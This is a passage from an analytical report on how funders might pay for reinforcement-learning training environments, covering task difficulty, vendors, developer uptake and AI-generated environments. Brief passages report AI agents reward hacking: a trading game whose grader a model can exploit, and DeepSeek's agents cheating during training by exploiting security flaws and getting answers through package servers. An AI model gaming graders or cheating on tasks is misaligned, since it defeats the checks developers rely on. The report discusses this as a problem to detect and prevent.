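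A grant that ends when the tasks are finished doesn't cover the cost of maintaining them. If a developer finds a flaw in a purchased set, it can send the set back to the vendor, but a free set that nobody maintains is easier to drop than to repair. A funder could make developers more likely to use a free set by paying its builders to fix problems during training.

### Why tasks must be neither too hard nor too easy

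Because GRPO scores each attempt relative to its group, the rarer result gets the larger advantage. In a group of eight attempts in which only one passes, the mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so:

advantage of the success = (1 − 0.125) ÷ 0.33 ≈ +2.65

advantage of each failure = (0 − 0.125) ÷ 0.33 ≈ −0.38

If seven pass, the sizes are reversed, and each success gets about +0.38 while the lone failure gets −2.65. In *INTELLECT-3*, a technical report on a Prime Intellect model, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. This changes the size of the advantages, but the model still learns nothing from a group with identical scores.

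For a task with pass rate *p* and a group of *n* independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is 1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Pass rate | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 70% | 94% | 99.7% | nearly 100% |
| 95% | 34% | 56% | 96% |

At a pass rate of 2%, about 85% of groups of eight would be wasted, while most groups of 64 would contain something to learn from. This helps explain why Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of 2 or 3%. Such a task would be a poor use of compute with groups of 16, the size that Prime Intellect and General Reasoning both used.

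The upper limit of about 70% needs a different explanation, because at that pass rate 94% of groups of eight attempts would still contain both passes and failures. Developers probably drop tasks above the limit because they have harder ones on which the model has more to gain. If so, a developer with few good tasks on a subject would keep using them past that limit. Senghaas and colleagues stopped sampling a problem only when every attempt at it passed. *LegoEnv* used tasks that a stronger "teacher" model had solved in one to six of eight attempts, and added 220 that the teacher had never solved.

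Training on tasks of the right difficulty can still improve a model very little. In *LegoEnv*, the pass rate rose from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The training reward kept rising after the pass rate levelled off, so the model was still getting better at the training tasks without a matching gain elsewhere.

### How a task set expires

A set of tasks that is ideal at the start of training may be mostly too easy by the end. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. After a number of training steps, the model starts to solve some of the tasks that were impossible at first, about when the easiest ones stop being useful for training.

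Outside builders have to guess how capable a model will be when RL begins, because they can test their tasks on public models but not on the one the developer is about to train. The tasks may be easier than the builders measured if the new model is stronger. They may also be harder, because a model at the start of RL has not yet had the training that made its predecessor good at such tasks. Ordering tasks in batches would let a funder adjust the difficulty after each new release.

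The range of difficulty that is useful for training can shift quickly. Frontier models scored below 2% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, when it came out. By early 2025, as Open Philanthropy noted, OpenAI was reporting 25% for its o3 model. Training tasks of the same difficulty would have gone from almost useless to well within the useful range.

### The share of training a set receives

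A developer that accepts a set still has to decide how often to use it. General Reasoning's program picks an environment first and then a task within it, so an environment doesn't get more training just because it has more tasks. Zarov and colleagues had about 2.2 million tasks available and used 30,509 of them, or 1.4%. If a funder delivered 5,000 patching tasks as a single environment, the program would initially sample it about as often as an environment with 50 tasks.

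The program then favours environments where the model's average reward is changing fastest over those where it has levelled off. An environment for an unfashionable skill could therefore get more training time, provided the model is learning from it. Senghaas and colleagues report that Prime Intellect adjusted its mix to balance performance across subjects. Under that approach, a skill that appears in none of the developer's tests could get less training time even while the model is improving at it.

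### Exclusivity and secrecy

A vendor can sell the same environment to several developers or sell exclusive rights to one. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much, so one exclusive sale brings in as much as four or five ordinary sales. Because few companies train frontier models, the premium compensates the vendor for losing much of its potential market.

A funder that wants every developer's models to learn a skill early should avoid exclusive deals, and can forbid them as a condition of paying for the work. But a developer gains no advantage over its rivals from tasks they all have, so it may be less willing to spend compute on them.

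Barber and Denain report that developers build environments in-house partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Builders are often secretive too. Brown told Sequoia Capital that many of the people his company works with keep their environments private and use the public ones for comparison. Outside-built environments can therefore reach a frontier model without appearing on any public list.

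Even the builders often can't find out how a customer used their work. One founder told Barber and Denain that the question of how use is split between RL and producing example solutions "would be pretty hard to answer." Another said that developers trailing the leaders tend to prefer fine-tuning on examples, because large-scale RL is difficult to set up. So an order is good evidence that a developer wanted the tasks, but weaker evidence that it used them for RL.

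A funder could supply the tasks cheaply on the condition that the developer report how many rollouts it ran. Failing that, the funder could hold back some tasks and test each new model on them. If a model improved much more on the held-back tasks than on comparable public ones, that would suggest the developer had trained on the rest of the set, though it could also have trained on something similar.

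### Documented uptake

Smaller developers do publish lists of what they trained on, and these lists include outside-built material.

| Model | Developer | Outside-built environments or task sets named |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-3 | Prime Intellect | Skywork-OR1, Acereason-Math, DAPO and ORZ-Hard (mathematics); MegaScience (science); SynLogic (logic); DeepDive (web research) |
| Nemotron 3 Super | NVIDIA | Reasoning Gym (varied reasoning tasks) |
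| Beam | Reflection AI | SWE-Gym and six other open software collections |
| Avalon-M1-Mini | General Reasoning | SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-rebench V2 (software); FineProofs-RL (mathematical proofs); Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 environments; several others |

Most of these sets cover mathematics or software, subjects every developer already wants. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists two safety environments, one to reduce needless refusals and one to make the model harder to manipulate into breaking its rules. But NVIDIA chose to add them, so they are not an example of an outsider steering a developer.

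Other groups supplied many of the problems in Prime Intellect's RL mix, but the company's own staff packaged them into environments. Senghaas and colleagues describe seven environments in the mix, and all seven are on the hub under Prime Intellect's own name. By the time of the report, the hub held more than 500 environments, and the run had used "only a small slice" of them. Seven in 500 is 1.4%, but that figure probably understates the company's willingness to use other people's work, because contributors had released the 500 over the preceding few months, some presumably too late for the run. Prime Intellect also used other environments from the hub to generate examples for fine-tuning.

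None of the four models is a flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Barber and Denain, whose interviewees included people at frontier developers, describe no case in which such a company trained on a free environment or on one that a foundation or government had paid for. Because these companies are secretive, this is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. But a funder who expects a frontier developer to adopt a donated environment is extrapolating from smaller companies, which have less money to build their own.

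The available figures don't give a single probability of adoption. The chance looks like perhaps one in a hundred for an unsolicited upload to a hub, and much higher for a well-known set on a popular subject, such as SWE-Gym. For a donated safety environment at a frontier developer, the estimate has to rest on assumptions about each step. Suppose the developer must notice the environment, approve its graders, find its difficulty suitable and give it a meaningful share of training. If each step has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the overall chance is 24%. With 90% at each step it is 66%, and with 50% it is 6%. An agreement with the developer before the work begins would settle the first step and let the builders design for the other three.

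## What developers would have built without outside funding

When a developer trains on a foundation's patching tasks, the foundation gains only the time until the developer would have had similar tasks anyway. Frontier developers have their own environment teams and can order from dozens of vendors, and either could probably build a first set of tasks within a few months. The time gained therefore depends mostly on how long the developer would have waited to work on the skill. That wait is probably months for skills that customers pay for. It could be two years or more for policy analysis, but developers don't publish the plans that would confirm this.

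### In-house teams

Job postings are the best public guide to who does this work. Three come from Anthropic. *Research Engineer, Environment Scaling* describes a team that builds training environments to make the company's models better at new kinds of work. The new hire would handle the whole process, from picking high-value tasks and designing rewards to managing outside vendors and measuring how much the model improves. *Research Engineer, Universes* describes a second team, which designs realistic environments for long tasks far beyond what current models can do. *Staff Machine Learning Engineer, Virtual Collaborator* describes a role training Claude, the company's model, for office work.

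OpenAI has a similar spread of teams. It tells applicants for its Codex research team, which works on AI agents, that the group builds its own data, environments and graders and follows them through major training runs. The *Researcher, Synthetic RL* listing describes another group that works with synthetic environments. The *Software Engineer, RL Training Infra* listing says a third team decides what can go into the final RL run. Even OpenAI's own groups therefore need that team to accept their work, and a donated set of environments would probably need somebody inside the company to argue for it.

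None of these postings gives a headcount. Anthropic advertised the Environment Scaling job at $350,000 to $850,000 a year, so a $10 million grant would pay 12 to 28 such people for a year. That may be about the payroll of one in-house team. Anthropic lists scaling RL data and environments as one of four goals for its entire RL organisation.

Developers may build environments in-house to avoid paying vendors' margins and to protect their secrets. *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an investigation by the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, describes reports that Chinese developers buy the same environments as Anthropic and OpenAI because they know those environments are good. An exclusive contract only partly prevents this, because a vendor that can't resell its replica of PowerPoint can still avoid its earlier mistakes when it builds a similar one for a competitor. Vendors can also leak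 data. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a feature on data vendors from the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor after a four-terabyte leak at Mercor.

Some developers already have data that a vendor would have to buy. Barber and Denain mention that Cursor can turn its users' activity into training tasks. Huxiu reports that records of users' actions sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each in China (roughly $150 to $450), and that a complete recording of an office task can cost about 10,000 yuan. Meta collects such records from its own staff. *Altering the Deal* describes how the company's Model Capability Initiative captures keystrokes, mouse movements and periodic screenshots, and says employees in the United States can't opt out.

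OpenAI has looked for similar material outside the company. Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI ζητά από συνεργάτες να ανεβάζουν πραγματική εργασία*, a Greek news item based on a report in Wired, says OpenAI and the vendor Handshake asked contractors to upload documents, spreadsheets and code from their past and present jobs. This gives developers a large supply of ordinary office and software work, but probably much less from people who repair old industrial software or write policy briefs.

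### In-housing and the growth of vendors

One founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing" as developers built up their data teams. A founder sees only some of the market, and the later evidence is mixed. Huxiu reports that developers have become stricter buyers. They now calculate the return on each purchase and run ablations, which compare a model trained with a dataset to one trained without it. They have also blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be very poor.

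Vendors, including Mercor, have still kept growing. A Scale AI executive told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that RL made up over half of the company's training work by February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Some of the vendors' growth comes from China, where American vendors sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data, ChinaTalk estimates. But China accounted for only 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so it can't explain much of Mercor's growth.

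Developers that spend more on environments overall can build more in-house and also buy more from vendors. The two go together to some extent, because the staff Anthropic hires to build environments also manage its vendors. Building in-house makes it harder to get a developer to use a donated set, since a developer with its own team needs less outside help. It has less effect on the replacement delay, because the developer chooses the skill whether it builds or buys.

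### How developers choose skills

Developers mostly train the skills their customers pay for. Mint's *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers* reports that Anthropic gets roughly 80% of its revenue from business customers. OpenAI got most of its revenue from consumers in early 2026, but by November businesses brought in more. This gives both companies a strong reason to train models on office software.

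Scale AI's Chetan Rane told Kantrowitz that some developers were concentrating on coding and others on business or consumer uses, and that he saw much more divergence than a year earlier. This is encouraging for a funder because it suggests that the order in which models learn skills depends partly on what companies choose to train, not only on what is technically easiest.

Developers also prefer skills they can grade. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, claims that a model can now learn almost any task that somebody can clearly define and score (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Foody sells environments and may be exaggerating, but his claim explains why vendors put so much work into graders. If customers want a skill enough, developers will pay for graders even when the task has no single right answer. For slide decks, an example from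 ChinaTalk, a vendor might hire management consultants and professional designers to write the scoring rubric. Grading difficulty is therefore likely to delay a skill most when few customers want it.

Easy grading alone isn't enough reason for a developer to build a task. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking, and a founder said they are easy to make but improve other abilities less than some tasks do. Huxiu's account of ablations also supports this, because a developer that measures how much each dataset helps will drop one that raises none of the scores it tracks.

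The recent history of RL gives a rough idea of how long developers can take to prioritize a plainly useful skill. OpenAI trained o1 on mathematics and coding in 2024, yet a founder cited by Barber and Denain was still expecting office workflows to "explode" in 2026. Some developers had started earlier. By the time Mercor bought it in July 2026, the startup Deeptune had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications and was already supplying frontier developers. Even so, heavy demand for training on office work seems to have come more than a year after demand for mathematics and coding. Part of that delay was probably technical, since early models were too poor at operating software to learn much from trying.

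### How long a replacement takes

Building the first tasks is fairly quick. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that human engineers need a few days to make a good new class of environments, though he marks the guess as uncertain with three question marks.

A large set of tasks takes much longer to build. Greenblatt prices an hour of a decent software engineer's time at $100, so a $2,000 task would pay for 20 hours of work. At that rate, 5,000 tasks would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 person-years, and a hundred people would need six months. According to one of Barber and Denain's founders, managing those people and checking their work is harder than finding them, partly because some contractors will be tempted to let a language model do the job.

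But the funder has to build its set too. Counting from the day the funded set is ready for training:

replacement delay = (developer's start + developer's building time) − (funder's start + funder's building time + time to get the set accepted)

If the developer and the funded team build at the same speed, the funder's head start is the time the developer would have waited before starting, minus the time spent making the grant and getting the tasks through the developer's checks. If the wait is shorter than those delays, the developer will finish first and the funder will have gained no head start.

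Developers already buy work that is close to *vulnerability patching*. ChinaTalk reports that vendors spend huge amounts on companies' code repositories because the histories contain bugs and their fixes. It also lists cyber among the fields in which vendors sell environments. A team with these repositories could pick out the fixes that closed security holes and add a working attack to the tests for each one. Customers who let an AI model write their code presumably want it to be secure, so a developer may well have started on common languages and web software already. It has much less reason to work on the control software of a water pump, which few customers own and which is hard to obtain. A funder would probably get a longer replacement delay by choosing neglected software like this.

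For *alignment research*, developers have both experts and a motive. OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments* (2026) describes the team behind MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, and PaperBench, in which a model tries to reproduce published AI research. Tasks on reproducing a study of a model's internals could use much of the same infrastructure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's stock market filing as a plan for "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. A company with such a plan will train its models to do AI research as early as it can.

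However, most of that motive concerns AI research in general. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports Anthropic's figures for a sample week in July 2026, when safety received 6% of the compute for AI research and development and 12% of the compute for the part that AI systems carried out. The higher second figure suggests that Anthropic relies on its models more in safety research than in its other research, so it has a use for models that are good at safety research. But the figures cover one week at one company, and 88% of the compute for AI-driven work went to something else.

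Developers will probably teach models to run experiments early, because all AI research needs that skill. They may wait longer to teach skills that only an alignment researcher would ask for, such as judging whether an experiment could have caught a deceptive model. The replacement delay could be close to zero for running experiments and about a year for the alignment skills.

*Forecasting* is in some demand. OpenAI includes "calibrated reasoning" in the work of the team that trains its agents. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events it considers 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Good forecasting also requires telling likely events from unlikely ones, which calibration alone doesn't guarantee. Businesses need forecasts of sales and prices, and developers can write questions about past events cheaply, without replicating any software. If developers are slow to train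 forecasting, it is most likely because other skills are more profitable.

*Policy analysis* has no answer key and few paying customers. Former officials could write rubrics for policy memos, as consultants do for slides, but a developer has little reason to hire them while businesses are asking for better spreadsheets. Models may still learn part of the skill from tasks in law and consulting. A developer could then have a model that is useful for policy analysis before anyone had built an environment for it, which would shorten the actual replacement delay.

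The table below shows the timelines these arguments might imply, in months from the funder's decision. It assumes that a developer needs three months to build its own first set and that the funded set is ready in month 6, after four months of building and two of checks. The starting dates are also assumptions, based only loosely on the history of office tasks.

| Skill | Developer would start in month | Developer's set ready in month | Replacement delay |
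|---|---|---|---|
| Patching common software | 0 to 9 | 3 to 12 | 0 to 6 months |
| Running alignment experiments | 0 to 6 | 3 to 9 | 0 to 3 months |
| Judgement specific to alignment research | 9 to 18 | 12 to 21 | 6 to 15 months |
| Forecasting | 6 to 18 | 9 to 21 | 3 to 15 months |
| Policy analysis | 12 to 36 | 15 to 39 | 9 to 33 months |

The timing of model releases shouldn't change these figures much. Anthropic's filing, as quoted by The Indian Express, says that staying competitive requires a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models, so a set of environments that misses one training run should soon be able to go into another. AI systems that write environments could shorten the longest delays considerably, because a developer might cover low-priority skills at little cost.

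ChinaTalk notes that vendors have an incentive to sell each environment to as many customers as they can before models outgrow it. A vendor that builds patching tasks with a foundation's money might therefore sell them to other developers without being asked.

### Better environments and the trend in AI progress

Greenblatt argues that better training environments are already part of the trend in AI progress. He wrote his essay in response to a prediction that progress was about to jump because developers had been training on poor environments and would see large gains once they got good ones. He thinks better environments drove a substantial share of the progress of late 2024 and 2025. In his view, the steady trend is the sum of many such advances, each of which seems enormous to the people working on it, and progress would have slowed without new ones.

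Greenblatt also considers the possibility that developers had only just begun to take environments seriously. Even then, he argues, the extra effort would come from other projects that were nearly as good, so the overall pace would barely change unless good environments were a far better use of resources than the alternatives and developers had so far missed most of the benefit. He sees little public evidence for that. His reasoning resembles the argument that share prices already reflect public information. It is weaker when companies lack the people to test every promising idea, because a developer short of engineers could overlook a very good investment for some time.

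A participant in an online debate on the same subject described developers as enormous pipelines that find economically valuable skills their models lack, build environments for those skills, and include the environments in the next big training run. These steps match Anthropic's description of its Environment Scaling job quite closely. The participant thought repeating them could automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if the models remained far less efficient learners than people. Another participant thought covering every skill by hand would be extremely slow and expensive, and took the need to do so as a sign that current models lack something essential to general intelligence.

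This disagreement is about how fast AI will improve overall, while a funder of environments wants to change which skills come first. Suppose a developer adds ten skills to its training every quarter, or one about every nine days, and vulnerability patching is thirtieth on its list. If a funder persuades the developer to put patching first, patching arrives almost nine months earlier, and each of the 29 skills that had been ahead of it arrives about nine days later. The developer still trains ten skills a quarter, so the funder would achieve its aim even if Greenblatt is entirely right about the trend.

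Both views help in choosing a skill. If developers constantly shift effort between projects of similar value, as Greenblatt believes, one donated set of environments is unlikely to speed up AI progress as a whole, which should reassure a funder who worries about acceleration. A funder can expect developers to soon build environments for anything businesses want, and to take much longer for most other skills, if they focus on economically valuable skills.

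Greenblatt also suspects that better methods of making environments will matter more than larger budgets. A funder could therefore pay for research on how to grade policy memos or alignment arguments, and publish the results. That would make it cheaper for every developer to train models to write them well, though developers could still choose not to.

### Crowding out

Crowding out can be partial. Suppose a foundation gives a developer $10 million worth of patching tasks, and the developer would have ordered 60% of them in the same period anyway. Only $4 million worth is additional, and the other $6 million saves the developer an expense.

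The money itself probably changes very little at a rich developer. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Ten million dollars is less than 0.01% of that, and a company with so much cash has presumably already ordered the environments it considers worth buying. Skilled staff are scarcer, and the engineers who would have managed the patching order can work on another environment instead, such as a replica of an accounting program. A smaller developer short of cash could spend the savings on another environment, with much the same result.

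Gifts aimed at safety could also displace a developer's own safety work. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and researchers, according to The Indian Express. If a foundation supplied tasks for alignment research, a developer could move some of its own safety staff to other work and claim to be training its models on as much alignment research as before. There is no evidence that any developer has done this, but outsiders would struggle to notice it.

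Outside funding can also crowd out other work by vendors. A foundation that hires an established vendor may take up the time of people who would otherwise have built tasks for an AI developer. That slows the developer's other projects a little, so the gift adds less to general AI capabilities, though models still learn the foundation's chosen skill earlier relative to other skills. Hiring security researchers who have never built environments would instead increase the total supply of people who build them, but the foundation would have to train and supervise these researchers, which vendors already find difficult.

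To reduce crowding out, a funder could ask vendors which proposals developers have turned down. A refusal is fairly good evidence that the developer wasn't about to order the tasks, but the funder also needs to know the reason. Offering the tasks for free might persuade a developer that found them too expensive, but probably not one that preferred to use its compute for something else.

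## What AI-generated environments replace

AI models can now write simple training environments for a few dollars each, and some developers train models on large numbers of them. Generation mainly replaces the engineering work of writing the environment's code, large sets of similar tasks, and graders for work that a program can check. People still have to supply real files, knowledge of what good work looks like in a profession, and graders for answers that no program can check. For a funder, generation shortens the replacement delay on easily graded skills and makes the funder's own tasks cheaper to build.

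### From a theme to a working environment

A generation pipeline is a program that calls AI models for one stage of the work at a time. *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete pipeline that uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to produce small text-based games.

The process starts with a theme, such as a dream world whose rooms obey odd physics. A model expands the theme into a description of the goals, rules and rewards, then turns that into a structured specification. Coding agents, which are models that can write and run programs, build the game from the specification. They also write a generator that produces levels, which correspond to tasks, and a validator that checks whether each level is winnable and estimates the highest possible score. The agents run the code, read the error messages and fix the code, up to 40 times.

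The pipeline then filters the games. A simple AI player makes a few moves in each one, and the pipeline discards any game that crashes or hangs. The generator then produces up to 15 levels per game, and a game with no valid level fails. A weaker model (GPT-4o-mini) and a stronger one (DeepSeek-V3.1) both play the remaining games. The pipeline discards a game if the weaker model consistently scores higher, because the score then probably has little to do with skill.

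Zhang and colleagues tried 100 themes. Of these, 90% passed the crash test, 96.7% of the remainder produced valid levels, and 74.7% of those passed the comparison between models:

0.900 × 0.967 × 0.747 = 0.65

Of the 35 failures, 22 came at the last stage. The code usually ran, but about a quarter of the working games had scores that didn't track ability.

### The cost of a usable environment

Zhang and colleagues give an average cost of $4.12 per environment. If that average covers all 100 attempts, each of the 65 usable environments cost $4.12 ÷ 0.65 = $6.34. If it covers only the successes, it leaves out the money spent on failures.

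Of the 100 themes, a model wrote 75 without help, at $4.33 each, and 45 of these (60%) passed. A person reviewed the other 25, which cost $3.48 each, and 20 (80%) passed.

average over all attempts = (75 × $4.33 + 25 × $3.48) ÷ 100 = $4.12

average over successes = (45 × $4.33 + 20 × $3.48) ÷ 65 = $4.07

The published average matches the first calculation, so a usable environment cost about $6.34. Zhang and colleagues kept only 36 of the 65 for their final collection, partly because some were too easy or too hard. Spread over those 36, the cost rises to about $11 each.

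Human review increased the pass rate from 60% to 80%. In the dream game, for example, the original theme mentioned strange rooms and a special key, while the revised version specified the possible actions, the 40-step limit and what counted as winning. Review reduced the cost of a usable environment from $7.22 to $4.35, excluding the reviewer's pay. At $100 an hour, a reviewer would have to finish each theme in about 80 seconds for review to save money. The better reason to pay for review is that it may improve the environments.

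These prices are a tiny fraction of the $200 to $2,000 that developers usually pay for a task, but the 36 games are small, averaging 471 lines of code and six available actions. A replica of Slack, or a vulnerable program with a working attack, takes far more work to build and check.

### What the filters miss

A game can pass every filter and still reward the wrong behaviour. In one of the 36 games, the player trades goods and currencies for profit. The grader adds up every gain without subtracting later losses, so a player who alternates between gains and losses can collect far more reward than profit. GPT-5 scored 139% of the estimated maximum. Zhang and colleagues say the estimate was conservative and the reward has no bug. But a model trained on this game could learn to trade back and forth without making a profit. Comparing a strong model with a weak one wouldn't reveal the problem,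 because the stronger model is likely to be better at exploiting the grader.

A more basic fault is that many generated tasks can't be completed. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that only 48.6% of the tasks in unfiltered AI-written web environments had a workable sequence of steps. Simple rules caught structural errors but missed faults that blocked the task partway through, and a single check by a language model also missed many of these. Small models trained on the unfiltered sites learned poorly because errors in the sites caused many of their failures. Training on verified sites worked better, especially when the model also received credit for partial progress.

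As with human-built tasks, a common safeguard is a reference solution that the grader accepts. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), a model rewrites the instructions, files, solution and tests together, and a task enters training only if the solution passes the tests. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) adds an AI judge that looks for leaked answers and contradictions between the instructions, solution and grader. The pipeline then repairs or rejects faulty tasks. These checks show that the parts of a task agree with one another, but if the same model wrote both the solution and the grader, both may contain the same mistake.

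Another problem is that AI-generated tasks can be too easy. *AutoGym* (2026) points out that models of the same class can generally solve tasks that a model writes in a single pass, so training on those tasks teaches them little. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a way to generate harder tasks. An AI agent gathers data for a category such as trip planning, writes tools for searching the data, and proposes an easy task with a solution and a grader. It then makes the task harder in steps, revising the solution or the grader whenever the solution fails the grader. DeepSeek kept the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

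Testing a task can therefore cost more than writing it. A hundred rollouts would cost $10 to $100 per task at the earlier software engineering estimate of $0.10 to $1 per rollout. The extra cost could be lower here, because planning a trip may take less computation than fixing software and a developer can use the same rollouts for training.

*SPADE* (2026) trains the model that designs environments alongside the model that learns in them, so the difficulty can increase as the learner improves. Still, a task can be solvable and suitably hard without resembling real work. Li and colleagues conclude in their survey that methods for checking correctness are well established, but that researchers have done much less work on measuring diversity, complexity and realism.

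### What models gained from generated environments

DeepSeek took a version of its model that had been fine-tuned but not trained with RL, and trained it with RL on the generated tasks alone. The model improved substantially on three benchmarks of tool use, in which a model uses software such as a booking system or a database. A comparison model whose RL covered only search and coding did not improve on them. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also reports that an earlier DeepSeek model solved 12% of 50 generated tasks on the first attempt, while GPT-5 solved 62%. The tasks were therefore hard enough to teach something even to models stronger than the one that wrote them.

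Academic groups report similar results for tool use. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes Agent World Model, a pipeline that gives each environment a database so that a program can check what every action changed. RL on more than 1,000 of these environments improved scores on a standard tool-use test and on tests unlike the training tasks. In *SynthTools* (2025), Castellani, Ye and colleagues generated 79,925 tasks across 6,800 environments. After training on rollouts from these tasks, Qwen3 models improved, including on tests that used real online services.

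The largest reported gains are in office work, though they came from fine-tuning on examples, not RL. Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University built 16,665 tasks in 40 professional fields for *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026). They fine-tuned two models on AI agents' attempts at the tasks, then tested the models on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work products, and APEX-Agents, which tests work with office tools.

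| Model before fine-tuning | GDPval before | GDPval after | APEX-Agents before | APEX-Agents after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | 45.5 | 73.6 | 5.0 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 79.4 | 82.4 | 25.7 | 29.9 |

The first model had not been through post-training, so part of its 28-point gain on GDPval probably came from learning to follow instructions and use tools at all. The second was already a capable agent and gained 3 points. A frontier developer adding generated environments to its own post-training is closer to the second case.

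Two other projects used generated tasks in successful training programs, but neither isolated the tasks' effect. *QUEST* (2026) trained research agents entirely on generated tasks and reports the best overall results among recent agents with public weights. Its training combined further text prediction, fine-tuning and RL. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes RL on more than 100,000 coding tasks drawn from real and generated data.

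### What developers say about models writing environments

DeepSeek gives the strongest endorsement of automated environment production. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its September technical report, says the company kept its training methods standard and put almost all its post-training effort into automating the production of tasks and environments. The company credits better generated data and environments with "essentially all of the observed gains". This is DeepSeek's judgement of its own work, and the scores in its charts, which rise as RL continues, reflect more computation as well as better tasks.

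For coding, the pipeline starts with a public software project or a difficult session from an employee or outside partner. One AI agent checks that the project runs and designs something to build or fix. Another prepares the files and tests, and removes traces of the answer. Several agents then attempt the task, and another reads their attempts to look for errors, mismatches between the tests and the instructions, and ways to reward hack. If it finds a fault, a repair agent fixes the task and sends it back for inspection. Each training run also gives DeepSeek new attempts to check.

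DeepSeek also trains its model to write tasks, rewarding it when they are difficult and correct, but says this ability "remains far from perfect". During RL, its agents often tried to cheat. Some exploited recently disclosed security flaws, and some got answers through the servers that supply software packages.

Other Chinese developers appear to take a similar approach. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), a paper on training small agents, cites technical reports on Qwen3, Kimi K2, MiniMax M2 and others as evidence that synthetic data is central to RL for agents. It adds that these developers don't release the data or explain in detail how they made it.

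However, "synthetic" can mean several things. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists 85,267 agent tasks, of which only 5% used an AI-generated environment. Another 59% were AI-written questions for a model to answer with a real search engine. The remaining 36% used existing problems and real tools. These included the GitHub bugs, for which an AI agent installed the software and got the tests running. By these counts, AI wrote questions and set up existing software much more often than it invented whole environments.

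The leading American developers reveal less about how they make their tasks. OpenAI's Synthetic RL job listing suggests that it also uses generated environments, but gives no number. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google Cloud and two universities, criticizes published generation methods. It argues that AI-written graders force developers to produce more tasks than they need and filter them heavily, and that even this can't guarantee correctness. The paper doesn't reveal how Google trains its Gemini models.

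### Two forecasts from 2025

In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues predicted that AI labs would favour quality over quantity in tasks within about a year. They expected labs to move away from procedurally generated tasks and tasks made by low-paid contractors, and to rely instead on full-time experts who would spend months developing the context for individually crafted tasks.

The prediction about generation was wrong for DeepSeek, which was focusing its post-training work on automated production a year later. It may have been right for some American companies, whose mix of tasks is unknown. Mercor's growth shows that developers were still paying for a great deal of human expertise in 2026, but it doesn't show whether they preferred carefully built environments.

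The reasoning behind the prediction, that bad tasks waste expensive compute, has held up better. DeepSeek responds to the same problem with repeated attempts, inspections and repairs, and AI models do much of this quality control. If a task uses $2,400 of compute, spending $100 on automated checks adds only about 4% to that cost. Erdil and colleagues seem to have underestimated how much of the extra spending on quality could go to computation instead of engineers.

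In 2025, Greenblatt also guessed that AI would need to complete tasks that take humans 24 hours at least 80% of the time before it could build high-quality environments mostly by itself. He expected this around 2028, with AI helping substantially before then and no sudden threshold.

Progress on ordinary coding tasks seems faster than Greenblatt expected. DeepSeek can use a series of AI agents to turn a public software project into a checked training task, and says it can do this automatically in bulk. But Greenblatt's estimate was about whole new classes of environments, and DeepSeek's staff designed the pipeline and chose its source material. Producing another thousand coding tasks with that pipeline is easier than working out how to train a model in a field nobody has covered. The 2026 evidence therefore supports his expectation of gradual progress, but it remains unclear when AI will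 work on new fields mostly autonomously.

### What generation does not supply

A generated task needs a way to check whether an answer is correct. Known attacks can test a vulnerability patch, and public records can show whether a forecast was right, so AI can write many tasks of both kinds once someone has provided the programs or dated records. It is much harder to test whether a model can judge an alignment experiment meant to catch deception, because someone would first need experiments whose correct interpretation was known, perhaps using models with deliberately planted faults.

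Real files are also in short supply. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* compares pairs of office workspaces built from the same expert plans, one filled with files from the web and the other with files written by a language model. The real versions had 5.4 times as many files and 2.4 times as many file types, and averaged 279 kilobytes, compared with 21.5 for the artificial ones. In the artificial versions, most of the relevant information was in a few easily identified files. A model that practised only on the artificial versions would get little experience of searching through a messy folder.

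The web has many such files, but rarely a company's internal records or a water pump's control software. DeepSeek gets some private material by encouraging employees and partners to use its latest model in their normal work and voluntarily send back records and complaints. Its pipeline then imitates the software they used and recreates situations where the model failed. These environments concentrate on skills that DeepSeek's employees and partners already try to use.

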